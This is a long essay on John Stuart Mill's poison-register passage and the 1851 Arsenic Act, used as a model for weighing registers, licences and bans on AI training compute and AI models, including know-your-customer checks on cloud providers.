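# Mill's Poison Register as a Model for Rules on AI Computing Power and AI Models

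## Mill's poison passage and the AI inputs at issue

In *On Liberty* (1859), the English philosopher and economist John Stuart Mill (1806–1873) defended what later writers call the harm principle, which holds that society may compel an adult only to protect other people. If an action concerns only the person who does it, others may advise or avoid him but not force him. Mill added that probable harm to others does not always justify interference. In the last chapter, he applied these ideas to practical cases, including the sale of poisons. He concluded that the law could require sellers to label poisons and record who bought them, but should otherwise leave buyers alone.

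Governments now face a similar choice over the computing power used to build AI systems and over the finished AI models. Both have many ordinary uses and some dangerous ones, and legislators and researchers have proposed record-keeping, permits and prohibitions for both. Applying the poison passage to these proposals extends Mill's argument to something he could not have considered. The nearest comparisons in print start from other precedents. *Can the regulation of hazardous substances help us think about regulation* (2020), a blog post that its writer calls a thought experiment, starts from the registration of chemicals such as pesticides, and *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026) draws on American steamboat and food law. Blasi (2024), in *Is John Stuart Mill’s On Liberty Obsolete?*, applies Mill to digital technology, but his subject is free discussion.

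### What Mill proposed for poisons

Mill argues that because poisons have innocent and useful purposes, any restriction on murderers also falls on everyone else who buys them. If murder were their only use, he says, the state would be right to ban their manufacture and sale. He then judges the available precautions by how much they burden innocent buyers.

A warning label does not burden legitimate buyers, since no buyer can wish not to know that what he has is poisonous. But if the law required a doctor's certificate in all cases, Mill writes, it would be "sometimes impossible, always expensive" to get poison for legitimate uses. He therefore rejects the certificate as a general requirement and proposes a register. The seller would record the time of the sale, the buyer's name and address, the exact quality and quantity sold, and the buyer's answer when asked what the poison is for. Where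 there is no prescription, the law might also require a third person to be present. Mill took the idea from Jeremy Bentham's "preappointed evidence", meaning proof that the law has people create at the time of an act in case of trouble later. Parliament had already required arsenic sellers to keep a book of this kind in the *Sale of Arsenic Regulation Act 1851*. The register would not stop anyone from buying poison, but it would make it much harder to use it on someone and escape detection.

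Mill discusses poisons alongside an unsafe bridge. If there is time to warn a traveller that the bridge may fall, and the danger is only a risk, others may do no more than warn him, because the risk is his own to run. A poison label is the same kind of warning. *Knowledge and Freedom* (2024), an economics paper on paternalism, takes up this part of Mill's argument and treats information as a substitute for intervention. The register concerns what a buyer might do to somebody else. Most of the worry about powerful AI is of that sort, so the register is the more useful model for AI rules.

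Mill accepts that governments may take precautions against crime, but he also warns that this preventive power is far easier to abuse than the power to punish, because almost any lawful activity can fairly be described as making some crime easier. Glod, in *Mill's Applications of the Harm Principle*, points out that if a remote chance of harm were enough to justify stopping people, restraint would reach into every part of life. Mill's description fits a general-purpose computer better than it fits arsenic, because a computer can make almost any offence easier, from fraud to stalking.

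### Compute, models and the firms that rent out chips

An AI model is stored mostly as a very large file of numbers called weights, which determine what the model produces from a given input. In training, the developer runs huge amounts of text, images or other data through the model, measures how far its output misses the target, slightly adjusts the weights to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. "Compute" means both the arithmetic this takes and the chips that perform it. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* calls it an umbrella term whose meaning shifts with context.

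Computation is measured in FLOPs, or floating-point operations, each of which is one arithmetic step such as a multiplication. *Compute Governance Literature Review* uses FLOP for the total number of operations that went into a model and FLOPS for the number a machine performs each second. Most of the rules at issue depend on the total.

The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP during 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a summary of an international review of the evidence. Nvidia's H100, a chip that many AI developers use, performs very roughly 10^15 operations a second. At that speed, with no time lost, one chip would need about 3,200 years to reach 10^26, and ten thousand chips would need a little under four months.

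Few developers own ten thousand such chips. Most rent them from cloud providers, companies that run data centres and sell access by the hour or under a longer contract. The Centre for Future Generations' *Double-edged tech* points out that OpenAI has trained its models on Microsoft's machines. A provider can cut off access to a rented chip at any moment, whereas a government cannot call back a chip once a firm has exported it. The provider also knows how much each customer uses, because it bills by the chip-hour, and it can convert chip-hours into total operations. Providers therefore already record one of the entries in Mill's register, the precise quantity sold.

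A seller of compute may not know who the buyer is. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, noted that American cloud companies had no obligation to verify customers' identities before giving them advanced AI compute. They proposed borrowing the know-your-customer (KYC) practice from banking, which requires sellers to check who a client is before supplying a service. Under their scheme, providers would check customers who use very large amounts of compute, keep records, and report those who match a profile the government regards as high-risk.

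The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) gives four reasons to record compute rather than the other ingredients of AI, data and algorithms. Advanced models require compute, and the amount used to train the leading ones has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. Large clusters of chips are physically conspicuous. Their owner can keep others from using them, but no one can do this with an idea or a dataset once it has leaked. Compute also comes in countable amounts. Arsenic had much the same properties, apart from being conspicuous, and they are a large part of what made a shop register possible.

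Finished models lack most of them. A developer can keep the weights on its own machines and let people use the model through a website or a paid connection, in which case it can still record users' names, as a shopkeeper would. Or it can publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model "open-weight". People can then copy the file from one another, with no seller to keep a register. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, another account of the 2026 international review, reports that misuse of open-weight models is especially hard to prevent and trace. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* estimates that open models lag closed systems by only a few months. For open-weight models, a register of buyers is close to impossible, and a record of developers and their releases is about the most the law can get.

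### Why both count as dual-use

In export law, "dual-use" describes goods, software and technology with both civilian and military purposes. The Centre for Future Generations traces this definition to the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export control agreement among 42 countries. Some American rules on pathogen research use the term more broadly, to include threats to public health and safety. The broader sense fits Mill's poisons, because it covers anything with both lawful, useful purposes and seriously harmful ones.

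Computing power clearly has both innocent and harmful uses, as Mill's poisons do. Several American universities hold between 100 and 300 H100 chips for academic research. On the arithmetic above, 300 of them would take more than ten years to reach 10^26 FLOP. The same kind of chip, in much larger numbers, could train a model that carries out sophisticated cyberattacks with little human help, a harm that Egan and Heim list. The Centre for Future Generations thinks it may be an overreaction to treat each chip as dual-use, since the concern is with large accumulations of chips.

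Useful and harmful uses are more closely linked in models than in chips, because the same capability can serve both. In her newsletter, the law professor Farahany gives the example of a public website of downloadable models, where a search for biomedical models brings up tools that could help someone design a new treatment or a new disease. The quantity someone acquires is a warning sign with chips but not with models, because one copy of a model is enough to cause harm.

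### Registers, licences and bans

A register records who obtained something, when, how much and for what stated purpose, and the sale goes ahead whatever the entry says. A licence is a permission that a person must have before buying, making or using something, and that someone else can refuse. A ban forbids the thing to everybody or to a named group. The medical certificate Mill discusses for poisons is a licence in this sense, because a doctor could refuse it. Mill did not oppose all licences. Later in the same chapter he accepts that only people of "known or vouched-for respectability" should sell drink for consumption on the premises, and that the state may withdraw their licence if the house becomes a haunt for criminals. That licence applies to the seller, whereas his objection in the case of poisons was to making every buyer get permission.

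Licensing also requires the state to know more than a register does. The official who grants a permission must have some idea of what is safe, and the Institute for Law & AI argues that where experts disagree about fundamentals, as they do on AI, rules made in advance can easily be too lax or too strict. The steamboat history in *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* illustrates this. An American act of 1838 required owners to obtain a licence of inspection, but Congress never defined a safe boiler, inspectors in different districts applied different standards, and boats kept exploding. With a register, the official doesn't have to judge what is safe, at least until something has gone wrong.

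The AI rules to compare with Mill's register are of three kinds:

- A reporting threshold is an amount, usually of training compute, above which a developer must notify the authorities or document what it is doing.
- A customer check obliges a cloud provider, or a company that sells access to a powerful model, to verify and record who its customers are.
- A model registry is an official list of AI models or their developers, with set information about each.

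A compute threshold determines who a rule covers but not what they must do, which can be much more than file a report. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) identifies the threshold in President Biden's October 2023 executive order as the first in force anywhere. President Trump revoked the order on taking office, but by then the European Union had included a threshold in its AI Act. California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million. Its requirements for developers went well beyond keeping a druggist's book, and included risk assessments and the ability to shut a model down completely.

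Customer checks can also turn from a register into a ban. Egan and Heim's scheme works as a register when providers verify and record their customers, but it would also let the government tell providers to deny service to particular customers, who would then be banned. Egan and Heim advise against a general ban. A July 2023 bill would have barred support for remote use of controlled chips by actors in China or Macau, and they expected such a measure to make American firms lose business while Chinese developers turned to other suppliers or their own chips. A registry becomes a licence once an official can reject an application and the developer may not proceed without approval. A rule's name is therefore a poor guide to what it does, and it is more useful to check whether, and at what point, someone can refuse.

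Some proposals are openly licensing schemes. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) examines a system of licences for AI models in the United States, and recommends that Congress exempt it from White House review and the usual public comment period so that regulators can keep pace with the technology. The reason is understandable, but the result would be a new preventive power with fewer of the ordinary checks on it, which is close to what Mill was worried about.

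### The order in which to judge a proposed rule

Mill's reasoning suggests a sequence of questions for any of these rules, and the sequence matters because an early answer can settle the case.

The first question is whether a thing has lawful uses. If it has none, Mill would allow a ban, and no register is needed. Almost nothing in AI is that simple, though a model tuned solely to design weapons might come close. If a thing does have lawful uses, it helps to know who the lawful users are, because a few dozen large companies can comply with a rule that would be too burdensome for a graduate student.

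The next consideration is the burden on those users, which includes money, delay, lost privacy and the chance of refusal. Mill's standard is that the register should be "no material impediment" to an honest purchase. Filling in a form is trivial for a company about to spend tens of millions of dollars on training, but a nuisance for someone who wants a single chip for an afternoon. This difference is the best argument for having a threshold.

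A poison register helps detection because an investigator who finds arsenic in a body knows what to look for and where it was sold. People tend to assume a similar gain for AI, but the investigator may not know that a model was involved, which model it was, or whose compute trained it. A rule that burdens honest users but would never help identify a culprit fails on this point, however light the burden.

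The fourth question is who keeps the records, which Mill's passage barely addresses. The arsenic seller kept his own book in his shop. But a government database of everyone who rents large amounts of compute, with their stated purposes, would greatly interest rival firms, foreign intelligence services and officials who want to use it for other ends. Mill's warning about preventive powers applies as much to the record as to the power to refuse a sale.

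Detection after the event may not be enough. A register deters people who fear being caught, and it depends on society being able to survive the harm and then punish the offender. Both conditions may fail when someone uses a model to help make a pathogen. If officials read the entries as they came in, they might stop a crime in time, and Mill did allow anyone to step in against a person "evidently preparing to commit a crime". But a register that officials read every day is more intrusive than one that a constable opens after a death, and it makes the custody question much harder.

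## The test Mill sets for preventive rules

Just before he discusses poisons in chapter V of *On Liberty*, Mill defends free trade, but he says that his principle of liberty is not the reason for it. Selling goods to the public affects other people's interests, so society may in principle control how producers make and sell them. Mill opposes such control where it fails to deliver the cheap and good commodities people wanted from it. He also treats rules against adulterated goods and rules to protect workers in dangerous trades as practical questions.

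He then treats separately the rules that aim to make an article impossible or difficult to get. His examples are Maine's ban on selling alcohol (the Maine Law), the ban on importing opium into China, and restrictions on the sale of poisons. These rules do raise a question of liberty, but for the buyer and not the seller. A farmer who cannot buy arsenic loses a choice about how to run his farm, while the druggist loses only some trade.

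Riley's student guidebook *Mill on Liberty* (1998) concludes that nobody has a moral right to produce or sell as he wishes. Riley argues that consumers do have a right to buy a product if it has uses that harm nobody else and producers can keep making it at a competitive cost. He adds the supply condition himself, to answer the worry that one person's purchase might deprive another, and he allows that very large purchases can disrupt a market for a time. A developer that bought most of a year's output of a scarce chip would be making such a purchase, and could not claim the farmer's protection.

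Mill's distinction between limits on sellers and limits on buyers affects how to weigh complaints about AI rules. If a cloud provider objects that checking its customers costs too much, its objection is economic, and a legislator can weigh the cost against the benefit as with any other business regulation. If a rule prevents a researcher from renting chips at all, Mill's concern for liberty applies. The largest buyers are harder to classify because a firm that rents compute to train a model and then sells access to that model is both a buyer and a seller. Mill would let society regulate its selling much more freely than its buying.

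### Why it is not enough that a thing helps criminals

Mill says the sale of poisons raises the question of how far the state may restrict people to prevent crimes and accidents. He warns that almost any lawful act can truthfully be said to make some crime easier. Rope can help a kidnapper, for example, and a rented room can help a forger. Whoever proposes a preventive rule therefore has to show more than such a connection, and in the rest of his paragraph Mill tries to say what else is needed.

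Mill would allow a ban on a poison if people used it only for murder. Taken literally, this condition is very demanding, since a single honest use would rule out a ban. Riley's version is looser, because he takes Mill to permit a ban on a product designed solely to injure others. The two versions could lead to different conclusions about an AI model that its maker had tuned to design weapons. A defensive laboratory might want to use such a model to test its own protections. Mill's wording would then rule out a ban, but Riley's would still allow one because of the maker's purpose.

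Riley treats the sale of poisons, which have honest uses, as a problem of ignorance. If the seller knew that a customer meant to murder his wife, society could plainly restrain the customer, and if the seller knew that the poison was for insects in the garden, society should leave him alone. At the time of the sale, nobody knows. Riley argues that choosing either answer outright would throw away the chance to find out which is correct. A register leaves the buyer free to act and keeps information the authorities may need to judge him later. The drawback is that if the buyer is a murderer, the authorities find out only after someone has died.

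Mill objects only to requiring a doctor's certificate "in all cases", and a few lines later he suggests that a buyer with a prescription need not bring a witness. Doctors can therefore vouch for buyers under his scheme, while someone without a doctor can still buy the poison with a little more formality. A compute rule could use the same design. A university might vouch for its researchers, and customers without an institution could show identity documents instead.

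In *John Stuart Mill and the Liberty of Inebriation*, a 2002 article against drug prohibition, Boire reads the passage more strictly. He thinks it limits the law to requiring warning labels, or at most to asking buyers for a name, an address and an explanation. He is right that Mill does not want doctors to control access to drugs. But he leaves out the time of sale, the quantity and the witness, which are much of what would help an investigator. The omission suits his subject, since he is writing about people who take drugs themselves, whereas Mill designed the register for buyers who might poison somebody else.

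### Bentham's preappointed evidence

Preappointed evidence is evidence that the law has arranged for beforehand. Most evidence in a trial exists by luck, because a neighbour looked out of a window or a boot left a print. Bentham devotes a whole book of his *Rationale of Judicial Evidence*, reprinted in *The Works, Volume VI*, to preappointed evidence. That book covers the formalities for contracts and wills, the records of courts and public offices, and the registration of births, deaths and marriages.

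Mill knew this material well because he had edited it. According to John Robson's introduction to *The Collected Works of John Stuart Mill, Volume XXXI* (1989), Bentham had begun the treatise three times, each time without referring back to the earlier attempt. Around the start of 1825 he asked Mill, who was eighteen, to turn the three masses of manuscript into one book. The work took up nearly all of Mill's leisure for about a year, and he then saw the five large volumes through the press. They came out in 1827. His father, James Mill, had struggled with the same papers years earlier, and had told Bentham that the section on preappointed evidence was "remarkably interesting" but no quicker to get through. More than thirty years after the book appeared, the younger Mill borrowed the phrase "preappointed evidence" for his poison register.

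Mill explains the idea through contracts, where it was already familiar to his readers. The law may refuse to enforce an agreement unless the parties signed it in front of witnesses. This is little trouble for people who really have agreed, but it is a serious obstacle to anyone who wants to invent a contract or hide circumstances that would make one invalid.

Poison sales differ from contracts in a way that affects how a register must work. Both parties to an honest contract want proof of it, and either may later need a court to enforce it, so the threat of not enforcing unwitnessed contracts is usually enough to make them find a witness. A poisoner wants no proof and will never ask a court to enforce the sale. The law therefore has to put the duty to record the sale on the seller, as Mill does, and presumably punish him if he neglects it. The register fails if the seller colludes with the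 buyer.

Even for contracts, Bentham thought formalities should generally not be enforced by voiding irregular documents. He preferred to treat the irregularity as a ground for suspicion. The same approach would suit a register, where a missing entry would be a reason to investigate but would prove nothing alone. If a data centre had run ten thousand chips for months without reporting a training run, an inspector could reasonably ask why.

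Bentham wrote that preappointed evidence has a "statistic" use as well as preventing lawsuits. It lets a government count things, a use Mill leaves out. Poison books would show how much arsenic people in a county buy, even if nobody there ever used it for murder. Some governments may want reports of large training runs mainly to keep track of the industry. That may be a good reason, but Mill justifies the trouble to buyers by the crimes that the record would help to expose.

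### What each entry contributes

Mill lists the register's entries without explaining what each is for. Suppose a man dies of arsenic. The exact time of each sale lets the police rule out purchases made after he fell ill. The names and addresses give them people to question. The quality and quantity show whether a packet could have held a fatal dose of the substance the doctors found.

The stated purpose is useful even though a murderer will lie about it, because the register preserves his lie. If he said he wanted to kill rats, but his servants never saw a rat or any bait, the police can challenge his story. Riley describes the register as giving evidence of how the buyer intends to use the poison. That is a slight overstatement, since the register shows only what the buyer was willing to say.

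Mill wants the third person present "to bring home the fact to the purchaser", so that he can't easily deny later that he bought the poison. A druggist might forget a face, or might keep quiet because he had sold carelessly. Mill asks for the witness only when there is no prescription, presumably because the prescribing doctor can identify the patient.

Mill ends the paragraph by setting a standard: the register should not materially hinder honest buyers, but it should be a "very considerable" obstacle to anyone who hopes to misuse the poison and escape detection. He does not define "material", but a natural reading is that an obstacle is material if it would lead some honest buyers to go without the poison, and that an obstacle to misuse is considerable if it would lead some dishonest people to give up their plans.

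Mill admits that the register limits liberty to some degree, since he says only that it involves no infringement "worth taking into account". Later in the chapter, when he discusses taxes meant to discourage drinking, he is stricter about money, saying that every increase in cost is a prohibition for those who cannot afford the higher price. By this measure, the average cost of a rule can be misleading. A registration fee that a large company would not notice could put compute out of a student's reach, which for the student would be the same as a ban.

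### A worked example of deterrence

Some invented numbers illustrate the two halves of Mill's standard. Suppose a murderer would gain 10 units from the crime and would count the punishment as a loss of 100. Without a register, he has a 5 per cent chance of conviction, so his expected penalty is 0.05 × 100 = 5. This is less than his gain, so he goes ahead if he acts only on this calculation. If a register raises the chance of conviction to 30 per cent, his expected penalty becomes 30, and the crime leaves him 20 worse off on average.

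The would-be murderer changes his mind when the chance of conviction passes 10 per cent. A register that raised it only from 5 to 9 per cent would help the police solve some murders but would not deter him. Among many possible murderers, the register that raises the chance to 30 per cent deters those who would gain between 5 and 30, but not someone who would gain 50.

The state could reach the same expected penalty without a register by making the punishment six times as severe. But murder in Mill's England already carried the death penalty, so the only option left was to improve the chance of conviction.

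Suppose each entry in the register takes five minutes and a district has 1,000 lawful poison purchases a year. Hardly anyone would go without rat poison to save five minutes, so the register is not a material impediment in Mill's sense. Together the buyers spend about 83 hours a year on entries, which is a small burden if the register prevents even one murder.

Most of the uncertainty is in the 30 per cent figure. If the murderer can use another poison that sellers do not have to record, his chance of conviction is still 5 per cent, and he will use that poison instead. The same is true if he can safely give a false name. The calculation also assumes that the offender weighs the odds and fears the punishment, which may be true of a man who is after an inheritance but not of someone who expects to die in the attempt. Only the historical record can show whether a real register could raise the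 chance of conviction as much as in this example.

### The stronger powers Mill allows

In the same chapter, Mill accepts several measures that go further than a register. They differ in whom they burden and in what the state must show before using them.

| Measure | Who bears the burden | What must be true first |
|---|---|---|
| Label | Almost nobody | The article is dangerous |
| Register | Every buyer, slightly | Criminals could readily use the article |
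| Stopping one person | That person | He is evidently preparing a crime |
| Restriction after a conviction | That person | A court has convicted him of violence while drunk |
| Licence to sell drink | The seller | Offences are especially apt to start in such places |
| Ban | Everyone | The article has no use except crime |

Private people as well as officials may stop someone who is evidently preparing a crime. A druggist could therefore refuse to sell arsenic, with or without a register, to a customer who asked how much would kill a man without anyone noticing. The word "evidently" limits this power because it requires evidence about what this particular person is doing. Buying arsenic is not such evidence, and fitting a description that officials regard as high-risk, as in Egan and Heim's scheme for compute, is not enough either. A match might justify keeping a record or looking more closely,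 but on Mill's wording it would not justify a refusal.

Mill's example of a restriction after a conviction is a man convicted of violence while drunk. The law may make him liable to a penalty if he gets drunk again, and to a heavier punishment if he then commits another offence. Riley explains that this man's history shows his drinking carries a significant risk to others, and that most drinkers pose no such risk. By the same reasoning, a court could restrict the compute available to someone it had convicted of using an AI model for fraud. Refusing compute to everyone of a certain nationality or profession would be harder to justify, because the state would then be relying on its beliefs about a group. However, Mill is writing about a government and the people who live under its laws, so a rule meant to keep chips from a foreign army needs a different defence.

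Mill allows more control of publicans than of druggists for two reasons. He thinks offences are especially likely to begin in places where people gather to drink. He also calls the dealers' interest in encouraging drunkenness "a real evil", which justifies the state in requiring guarantees from them. Besides the licence, he therefore allows limits on opening hours where the police need them to keep watch. But he rejects limiting the number of beer-houses to make drink harder to get, because that inconveniences everybody on account of the few who would abuse it. Riley adds that any number of houses could be acceptable, even open at all hours, if there were enough respectable keepers and policing were practicable.

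This argument would give some support to a licence for cloud providers and much less to a cap on how much compute the public may rent. The support for the licence is only partial because a publican earns more when his customers drink too much, but a cloud provider doesn't obviously earn more when its customers commit crimes. Mill's other reason fits better, since a provider's machines can be the place where a customer prepares or carries out an attack.

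### How far registers could spread

In *The Elements of Politics*, Henry Sidgwick, a Cambridge philosopher a generation younger than Mill, counts labelling poisons and keeping buyers' names and addresses among the burdens so slight that no one would hesitate to impose them, provided experience shows the measure to be "at all efficacious". For heavier burdens, he would weigh the annoyance and cost, including any loss from making producers use a more expensive process, against the harm that experience shows the rule can prevent. He thinks there is no general rule for where to stop, except that a milder measure is usually better if it works.

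Sidgwick's condition improves on Mill in one respect, because it would oblige a legislator to look for evidence. Mill reasons that a register would make undetected poisoning much harder, but he offers no evidence for this. But Sidgwick says less about abuse. He weighs preventive measures case by case, and in this discussion he does not share Mill's suspicion that the power to prevent crime is unusually easy to misuse.

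Sidgwick's other examples show how the idea can extend beyond poison records. He also includes laws that require printers' and publishers' names on publications, and the compulsory registration of mortgages. The printer's name helps someone who has been wronged find the person responsible, but it would help an official find the printer of an unwelcome pamphlet just as well. Riley applies Mill's register to guns as well as poisons without defending the step.

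An opponent could fairly say that Mill's reasoning leads to a register of everything, which is the sort of preventive power he warned about. Mill would allow precautions like the poison register for any "articles adapted to be instruments of crime", and that could include kitchen knives, hammers, cars and computers. Shortly before this, he says that almost any lawful act can make some crime easier.

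The best reply is that the limit comes from Mill's closing standard, which not every article can meet. Suppose that 20 of a town's 10,000 adults have bought arsenic in the past six months. If someone dies of arsenic, the register reduces the list of likely suspects from 10,000 to 20. If 9,500 of the adults own kitchen knives, a knife register would reduce the list only to 9,500, which is no help. Suppose also that stabbings leave enough other evidence for a 60 per cent chance of conviction, and that a knife register would raise this to 61. A murderer with a gain of 10 already faces an expected penalty of 60, so the register is very unlikely to affect his decision. Yet a million knife purchases, at five minutes each, would take buyers over 83,000 hours.

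A register is therefore worth having when an article has few buyers and investigators can trace crimes to it that would otherwise be hard to solve. Arsenic fits this description well, and guns fit it partly, since investigators can sometimes trace a bullet to a particular gun. Very large amounts of compute also have few buyers, but it is doubtful that an investigator could trace a harm back to the training run behind it.

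This reply was stronger in 1859 than it is now. It relies partly on the time that honest buyers lose, and a shop till or a cloud provider's billing system can now record a sale automatically. An automatic knife register would not impede anyone from buying a knife. Mill's standard covers only impediments to obtaining the article, so it leaves out the privacy people lose when somebody else can look up everything they have bought.

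Keeping the limit requires arguments from elsewhere in the chapter, such as Mill's warning about the abuse of preventive power and his claim near the end that adding to a government's power unnecessarily is a "great evil". If those arguments apply to records as well as to refusals, a register needs a justification even when it places no burden on the buyer. Anyone who proposes a register for compute would then have to say which offences it would help to solve, even if the billing software filled in every entry and the customer never noticed.

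## Britain's poison registers and what they achieved

When Mill recommended a register of poison sales in 1859, British law had already required one for arsenic for eight years. The *Sale of Arsenic Regulation Act 1851* (the Arsenic Act) is the nearest thing to a trial of his idea, although Parliament included some precautions he did not ask for and left out one he wanted.

The idea was older than the Act. Ten years before Ireland joined the union, the Irish Statute Book's *Apothecaries' Hall Act, 1791* already made buyers sign for arsenic, and a buyer the druggist didn't know had to find somebody to vouch for him. Bartrip (1992), in *A "Pennurth of Arsenic for Rat Poison"*, calls the later national Act the first restriction on selling poisons in the United Kingdom, but he also mentions local Acts for Manchester and Stockport that were stricter, since they covered prussic acid as well as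 arsenic and required two witnesses.

### The figures behind the Arsenic Act

Before 1851 anyone could buy arsenic from a grocer. A magazine article of the time described a little girl in a village shop asking for two ounces of arsenic along with tea, sugar, currants, herrings and flour. Farmers dipped sheep in it, doctors prescribed it, and manufacturers coloured wallpaper and toys with it. The white powder has no taste or smell, so a cook could mistake it for something harmless and a murderer could hide it in food.

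Campaigners for a law relied on a parliamentary return of 1839, in which coroners in England and Wales reported 540 deaths by poisoning in 1837 and 1838, 185 of them involving arsenic. Bartrip doubts that the figures prove a crisis. They are probably incomplete, because the coroner for Middlesex sent no return and doctors often could not tell what had killed a patient. William Farr, who ran the statistics of the General Register Office, estimated 500 to 600 poisoning deaths a year in England alone, about 100 of them from arsenic. His arsenic figure roughly matches the coroners' yearly average, and his total is about double theirs. Farr also found that only 15 of 3,839 violent deaths in a group of cities and country districts were from arsenic.

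Few of these deaths were murders, as far as anyone could tell. Courts in the United Kingdom tried 239 people for murder or attempted murder by poison between 1839 and 1849, about 22 a year. Some poisoners must have escaped suspicion. The Marsh test of 1836 could detect small amounts of arsenic in a body, but an inexperienced chemist could get contradictory results. Even so, Bartrip agrees with other historians that the main danger was accidental poisoning at home and at work.

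Both the campaign and the law were nevertheless aimed at "secret poisoning". The Act's preamble gives only one reason, that the unrestricted sale of arsenic "facilitates the Commission of Crime". Mill later warned that this is true of almost any lawful activity. A list of buyers also does not prevent accidents like one Bartrip describes, in which a toddler climbed up to a cupboard, ate mouse paste and died.

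### What the Act required

Before handing over arsenic, a seller had to record the date, the quantity, the stated purpose, and the buyer's name, address and occupation. The buyer and seller both signed the entry. If the buyer could not write, the seller wrote "cannot write" in place of the buyer's signature. A buyer the seller did not know needed a witness who knew them both, and the witness also signed. Nobody could sell arsenic to a minor.

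The seller also had to mix an ounce of soot or half an ounce of indigo into each pound of arsenic to colour it. Arsenic for farm use always had to be coloured. A buyer who wanted it for something else, and who said that the colouring would spoil it, could have it white, but only in lots of ten pounds or more. At the 1860s price of a penny or twopence an ounce, ten pounds of arsenic cost between 13 and 27 shillings, which would put off most people who wanted enough to kill someone.

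Two magistrates could impose a fine of up to £20 on a careless seller, a buyer who gave false details, or a witness who vouched for a buyer they did not know. The Act exempted medicines made up on a doctor's prescription and wholesale supplies to shops.

| | Act of 1851 | Mill's proposal of 1859 |
|---|---|---|
| Articles | Arsenic in colourless forms | Any article suited to crime |
| Label | None required | Yes |
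| Entry | Date, quantity, purpose, name, address, occupation | The same, with exact time and quality, but no occupation |
| Signatures | Buyer, seller and any witness | Not mentioned |
| Witness | If the seller does not know the buyer | If the buyer has no prescription |
| Colouring | Yes, with one exception | Not mentioned |
| Age limit | Adults only | Not mentioned |

It is odd that the Act did not require a label, since a label is the cheapest precaution and would have helped prevent accidents. The Act's witness rule was also milder than Mill's, because a regular customer could buy alone.

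The minister in charge of the bill, the Earl of Carlisle, had much the same standard in mind as Mill. According to Hansard, the official report of parliamentary debates, he wanted rules that were hard to evade but did not unnecessarily obstruct people with a legitimate purpose. The Earl of Mountcashell doubted that the bill would work and preferred the French rule, under which buyers needed an order from a medical man. So a member of the Lords had already recommended the kind of medical requirement that Mill argued against.

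### The proposal to sell only to men

The medical and pharmaceutical societies that lobbied for the Act wanted shops to sell arsenic to adult men only, and Carlisle put this restriction in his bill. Mill objected in a letter of 5 May 1851 to the Home Secretary, Sir George Grey (*The Collected Works of John Stuart Mill, Volume XIV*), calling the clause a "gross insult to every woman in the country". He wrote that men outnumbered women four to one in the criminal records, and that the only ground for the clause was that two or three recent and notorious poisoners had been women. He argued that if the last few murderers had been red-haired men, Parliament might as well have banned red-haired men from buying weapons.

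That argument applies to any rule that targets a class of customers after a notorious case. A few crimes that reach the newspapers are weak evidence of how dangerous the class is, and the rule burdens everyone in it.

The clause did not survive, and the Act refers only to a "Person of full Age". Bartrip attributes the change to protests from women and believes that the bill left the House of Lords in its final form. But in his letter Mill quotes the words "other than a male person of full age" from the bill then before the Commons, so the Commons probably removed them before passing the bill without debate on 23 May. Nothing shows that Mill had any influence. He noted on his draft that his letter had been "only officially acknowledged".

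The letter is also hard to reconcile with Mill's later view. He told Grey that even if the bill's restrictions applied equally to men and women, they would treat everyone except the government and its agents as children. He described such a law as "timidity & over caution". Eight years later, in *On Liberty*, he thought that a similar register involved no significant loss of liberty. He may have changed his mind, or his 1851 objection may have been mainly to the soot requirement and the ten-pound rule, neither of which he ever proposed.

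### What doctors and pharmacists stood to gain

The Provincial Medical and Surgical Association, which later became the British Medical Association, was the main group pushing for the Act. In 1849 Jonathan Toogood, a doctor in Torquay, asked it to act after a Bridgwater woman was hanged for murdering four of her family. The association petitioned Parliament for a poison book, witnesses, licences for retailers, and arsenic mixed with something easy to detect in food.

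Bartrip credits the doctors with some public spirit, but he thinks they also had much to gain. Many people took their ailments to unqualified druggists, who prescribed over the counter in competition with doctors. If the public came to see druggists as reckless with poison, some of those patients might go to a doctor instead. The association was also asking Parliament to reserve medical practice for qualified men, and a campaign against murder made the association look less selfish.

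The Pharmaceutical Society, founded in 1841, wanted a monopoly for chemists who had passed its examinations. The law did not yet define a chemist, so if Parliament had banned grocers from selling poisons, a grocer could have evaded the ban by painting "Chemist and Druggist" over his door. The society used this loophole to argue that Parliament should first decide who was qualified.

The society also surveyed its members. Of the 993 who replied, 761 sold arsenic, and almost all of these claimed that they already asked buyers who they were and what they wanted it for. The society concluded that unqualified sellers were the real danger. This is weak evidence, because the members were reporting to the society on their own conduct. However, those who gave an opinion said by two to one that a ban on the retail sale of arsenic would be desirable, which went against their commercial interest.

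Bartrip even says that the two professions "hijacked" the arsenic question. Their proposals did improve the bill by adding the signatures, the witness and the colouring. But the doctors' request to restrict sales to the medical and pharmaceutical trades failed because the law could not yet identify the members of either trade. Grocers could therefore still sell arsenic if they recorded the sales in a book, and Parliament gave nobody the job of checking it.

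After a run of criminal poisonings in 1855 and 1856, ministers introduced several bills on the sale of poisons. The Pharmaceutical Society would accept wider poisons rules only as part of a law that reserved pharmacy for qualified people, so it successfully opposed the bills, which delayed further reform.

### What happened after 1851

In at least one early conviction, magistrates fined a druggist in Accrington £5 for selling uncoloured arsenic to a minor. But Alfred Swaine Taylor, a leading expert on poisons, told a parliamentary committee in 1857 that he had never heard of a penalty under the Act. He believed it was "much violated", though he allowed that it had done some good.

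Taylor investigated the retail trade for the government's chief medical officer, and by 1864 he called the Act "a dead letter, so far as the public safety is concerned". The better druggists no longer sold arsenic in small amounts, but grocers, oilmen and village shopkeepers still sold it to anyone with an excuse, often in its white form. He took the many deaths from white arsenic as evidence that these sellers were ignoring the law.

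Bartrip concludes that the Act might as well never have been passed, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Nobody counted how many shops kept a register, how many entries were honest or how many convictions there were, and the deaths in Taylor's figures included accidents and suicides as well as murders. Jacob Bell and Theophilus Redwood, two pharmacists who wrote a history of their profession, thought that murderers had begun to use arsenic less. If they were right, the register may have contributed, but so may better chemical tests and the publicity around arsenic trials.

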